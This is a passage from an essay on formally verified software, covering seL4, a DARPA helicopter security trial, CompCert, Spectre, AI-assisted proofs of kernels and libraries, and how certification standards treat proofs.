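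For one type of ARM processor, a further proof links seL4's C code to the machine instructions the compiler produced. This closed the gap between program and machine code that Boyer and Moore had complained about in 1985, except for the low-level code, start-up code and hardware behaviour that seL4's developers list as assumptions.

### A helicopter under attack

A kernel does little by itself, and nobody was going to prove correct all the software that runs on top of one. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) therefore paid for a trial on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. Its designers had thought about safety but not security. In 2013 professional attackers working for DARPA broke into the original version and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

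The helicopter has a flight computer, which does the flying, and a mission computer, which talks to the ground station and handles the camera. The mission software was a single large program running on Linux. Boeing's engineers, most of whom were not specialists in proof, rebuilt it in stages:

1. They put the whole program, Linux included, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security but made the next steps possible.
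2. They split the program between several virtual machines, with only narrow channels between them.
3. They rewrote the communications, encryption and mission-planning parts to run directly on seL4, in a language that rules out certain kinds of crash. The camera software stayed on Linux, and the engineers assumed that an attacker could take it over.

The networking code was ordinary C with no proof of correctness. An attacker who took control of it could tamper with messages but could not forge a command to the flight computer, because another part of the system held the encryption keys.

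In February 2017 the helicopter flew around some hills near Mesa, Arizona, while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The FAA required a safety pilot on board, but the pilot never touched the controls. The attackers had all the code and documents and started with full control of the camera's virtual machine, but they could not break out of it.

Anderson's panel had warned in 1972 that a failed attack leaves a system's security unknown. This one is more informative than most, because the attackers began inside the system and the kernel proof explains why they got no further. But the engineers reasoned only informally from the kernel's properties to the security of the helicopter, assumed that the encryption was sound, and ignored radio jamming. No one proved that the flight software flies the helicopter properly, either. As Rushby had pointed out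 in 1989, a kernel can prevent interference between programs but cannot ensure that they work correctly.

### Where verified software still fails

While the seL4 team checked a compiler's output for one program, the developers of CompCert, a compiler for a large part of the C language, verified the compiler itself, so every program it translates benefits. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) dates this work to 2005. CompCert rewrites a program in a series of passes, and each verified pass has a proof that the new version behaves like the old one. A pass that turned y ≤ r into y < r in the division routine would have no valid proof. The proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

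In 2011 Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr reported a severe test of compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They generated random C programs, each with only one correct result, and compiled each one with several compilers. If the compiled versions gave different results, at least one compiler was wrong. They found more than 325 previously unknown errors, many in compilers that most programmers relied on. In CompCert they found only a few, all in parts that had not been proved correct, and they spent about six years of processor time on it without finding an error in a verified pass.

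This is some of the best evidence that proof works, because the same test exposed faults in every other compiler they tried.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) examined three verified systems in which several computers cooperate over a network, and found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Some were in the specifications and some in the verification tools. Most were in the unverified code that connected the verified code to the operating system, where the developers had made wrong assumptions about files or the network. Many of the bugs had serious consequences, such as crashing servers or giving users wrong answers.

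Both studies found the errors in the parts just outside the proofs. Testers can use this to decide where to look, but certifiers approve the whole product, so they have to worry about those parts too.

### Spectre

In January 2018 researchers announced Spectre, an attack that a correct proof about a kernel would not have prevented. It exploits the guesses that fast processors make to save time. When a processor reaches a check before it has the data it needs, it guesses the outcome and carries on, then discards the results if the guess was wrong.

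Suppose a kernel routine may read entry i of a table only if i is less than 16. The attack works like this:

- The attacker asks for valid entries many times, so that the processor comes to expect the check to succeed.
- The attacker then asks for an i so large that it points at a secret elsewhere in memory.
- The processor guesses that the check will succeed, reads the secret, and uses its value to choose another location to read.
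- The processor discovers the mistake and discards what it read. But a copy of the last location stays in the cache, a small, fast memory.
- The attacker times a read of each possible location. The fast one reveals the secret.

The usual mathematical model of a processor describes what its registers and memory contain after each instruction. In that model the check fails and the forbidden read never happens, so a proof that the routine never reads outside the table is valid. The real processor still leaks data through timing, a kind of covert channel that seL4's developers had explicitly left out. To rule out the leak, a prover would need a model of how the processor executes instructions speculatively and what it leaves in its caches, and manufacturers seldom publish those details in full. Few earlier examples had so clearly illustrated Fetzer's 1988 objection that a proof cannot guarantee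 what a physical machine will do.

### AI writes the proofs

For years after 2009, few organisations could afford to follow seL4. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this. Language models often produce plausible nonsense, but it does no harm here because a proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. People need to trust only the checker, as with Edinburgh LCF in the 1970s.

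In June 2026, the Lean FRO, which develops the Lean proof checker, reported that Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore had verified a safety check in the compiler for Move, a programming language for digital contracts. The proof was 39,000 lines long and took 27 working days with Anthropic's model Claude, compared with an estimated five to six months without it (Lean FRO, 2026). Claude handled repairs and routine cases, but Sergey still had to find the new proof strategies.

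The closest comparison with seL4 is xv6, a small version of Unix used for teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reports a proof of the xv6 kernel, completed with AI agents in 102 days, including the time needed to develop the method. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, contains a file system and runs on several processor cores at once. Its programmers had not designed it for proof. The proof covers the bytes that the processor runs, so it does not depend on trusting the compiler.

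One of their theorems states that when a user types the command "echo hello world", the system can reply only with "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. The proof has to cover everything the kernel does to produce those two words, including how it handles memory, the disk and interruptions from other devices. In the process, they found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would have crashed it.

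The theorem does not guarantee that the system replies. A kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it, just as an endless loop satisfies Hoare's conditional correctness, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system to check that it did reply. They also have not yet proved that one program cannot leak data to another. Preventing such leaks was the main purpose of the kernels of the 1970s.

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project in which Anthropic and a company called Theorem tried to prove less about many more programs. Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random data and check for crashes. Claude turned these tests into mathematical statements and proved them.

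The work covered 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For each one, the statement is that the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. An input of that size has up to about 500 million binary digits, so there are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs, and a fuzz test can try only a negligible share of them.

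When a statement was false, trying to prove it could show why. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that the fuzz tests had missed, such as a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. The proofs came to about 180 million lines. They do not cover programs that run several threads at once or load other code while running, and they assume the hardware works correctly.

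The proofs also apply to code compiled for RISC-V processors, whereas most servers and personal computers use the more complicated x86 design. Eight days later, the security company Zellic announced a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86 (Leip 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). The company believes this is the first public proof of its kind.

A more important limit of these no-crash proofs is that a program can be useless without crashing. A decompression library that always returned an empty file would pass them all. For a few programs the project proved more, for example that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software follows the published standard.

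### The old obstacles

The labour of writing proofs has shrunk most. If both xv6 authors worked on all 102 days, they verified about 33 lines of code per person per day, about 19 times the seL4 rate. The comparison is rough, since the two teams proved different things and others may have helped. AI also writes very long proofs. The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for each line of code, while seL4's had 23. A machine checked the xv6 proof, so the length that had troubled De Millo and his co-authors did not matter.

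Costs are harder to compare. In *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, Fonseca thinks AI companies currently sell their models' work below cost and expects some people to go back to cheaper, less thorough methods if prices rise.

Experts are still needed, though each can do far more. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude could complete many difficult steps alone but needed an experienced person to manage it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the structure of the proof themselves and gave their agents instructions about three times as long as their paper. Zeldovich was also one of Anthropic's co-authors, so these two successes do not show what a team without such experts could do.

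Changing code used to be one of the strongest arguments against proof, because a single altered line could invalidate years of work. Engineers at the messaging service Signal now maintain proofs for their new encryption code, though only for its core, as part of their normal work. According to Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, the proofs run automatically, and the engineers get a warning when a change breaks a condition the code relies on. If a machine can repair a proof within days, a certifier could in principle ask for a new proof with each patch, which would ease the conflict between patching quickly and recertifying carefully.

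Wrong specifications are now a larger share of the problem. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a company that sells help with this, but the evidence supports them. For example, de Moura, who leads the development of Lean, reports that a general-purpose AI translated zlib into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file under one gigabyte always gives back the original. A program that copied its input unchanged, both when compressing and when decompressing, would satisfy the same theorem. The AI's version also passed zlib's test suite, which such a program would presumably have failed.

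Google DeepMind's work on Signal shows how large a specification can become. In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), AI agents proved security properties of Signal's main library at the level of machine code, including that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. The agents wrote 6.5 million lines of proof. A checker accepted a proof only if it matched the specification that people had approved, so an agent could not succeed by changing what it had to prove. But the result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which people have to trust.

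Tests can help here. For the Anthropic project, Claude also wrote a program that runs a subset of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. The team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this program and the ordinary version of Python. The results matched in 99.95 percent of cases, and the differences were known special cases. The xv6 proof also exposed an error in the official model of the RISC-V processor. Such errors worry a certifier more than mistakes in a proof, because a proof checker can accept a valid proof that relies on an incorrect model of the processor.

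AI has done little about covert channels. Noninterference proofs can cover storage channels, as seL4's does, and AI may make such proofs easier to produce. But timing channels come from sharing a processor and its caches, and the only general remedy is to share less, which slows the system now as it did in the 1970s.

Honeywell and DEC lacked demand for their A1 systems, but companies such as Amazon, Apple and Microsoft now want verified code. Amazon rents virtual machines to strangers who may share one physical computer, much like the users Bernard Peters worried about in 1967. In December 2025 it announced a small kernel to keep these customers' machines apart. Paulson, who worked on the project, reports that the team took three years and 260,000 lines to prove that a core part of the kernel meets its specification and protects customers' data. Apple has verified its code for two new encryption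 standards, in a library that runs on 2.5 billion devices, according to Reinhardt. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes similar work done with the help of AI agents.

These companies would suffer if the code failed, so they do not need customers to pay extra for a rating. But their proofs cover kernels and encryption, where a small amount of code protects a great deal. Nothing yet suggests that anyone would pay for a proof of a whole office suite, even at the new prices.

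### Proof in certification today

Certifiers permit proof of code but hardly ever require it. In 2011, aviation's standards body published DO-178C along with DO-333, a supplement on formal methods. The supplement lets developers meet some of DO-178C's objectives with proofs instead of reviews or tests. They must write the requirements in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning and justify every assumption. They must also show that their method is sound, meaning that it never reports that a property holds when it might not.

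For example, a developer could prove that a routine always keeps a control surface within its limits, rather than test it at selected values. If the proof concerns the source code, the developer also has to show that the compiled program behaves the same way, and a compiler like CompCert could help with this. Some tests on the real computer are still required, because no proof about a program can confirm that the hardware matches the model. Airbus had replaced some tests of individual routines with proofs for the A380 before DO-333 existed.

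DO-333 removes an unfair disadvantage, since a developer who proves a property no longer has to test for it as well just to satisfy the guidelines. But the kind of approval stays the same, because a proof counts towards the same list of objectives as a test would, and a developer who proves more than the list requires does not get a higher level for it.

The Common Criteria give even less credit for proving code. Part of the Little Bird's method used a program that sets up seL4 when the computer starts. The developers had proved only a model of this program and considered it a weak point, but they noted that even this was more proof than EAL7, the top level, requires. The American scheme now tests operating systems against a fixed list of features and has no grade where a proof of the code would count.
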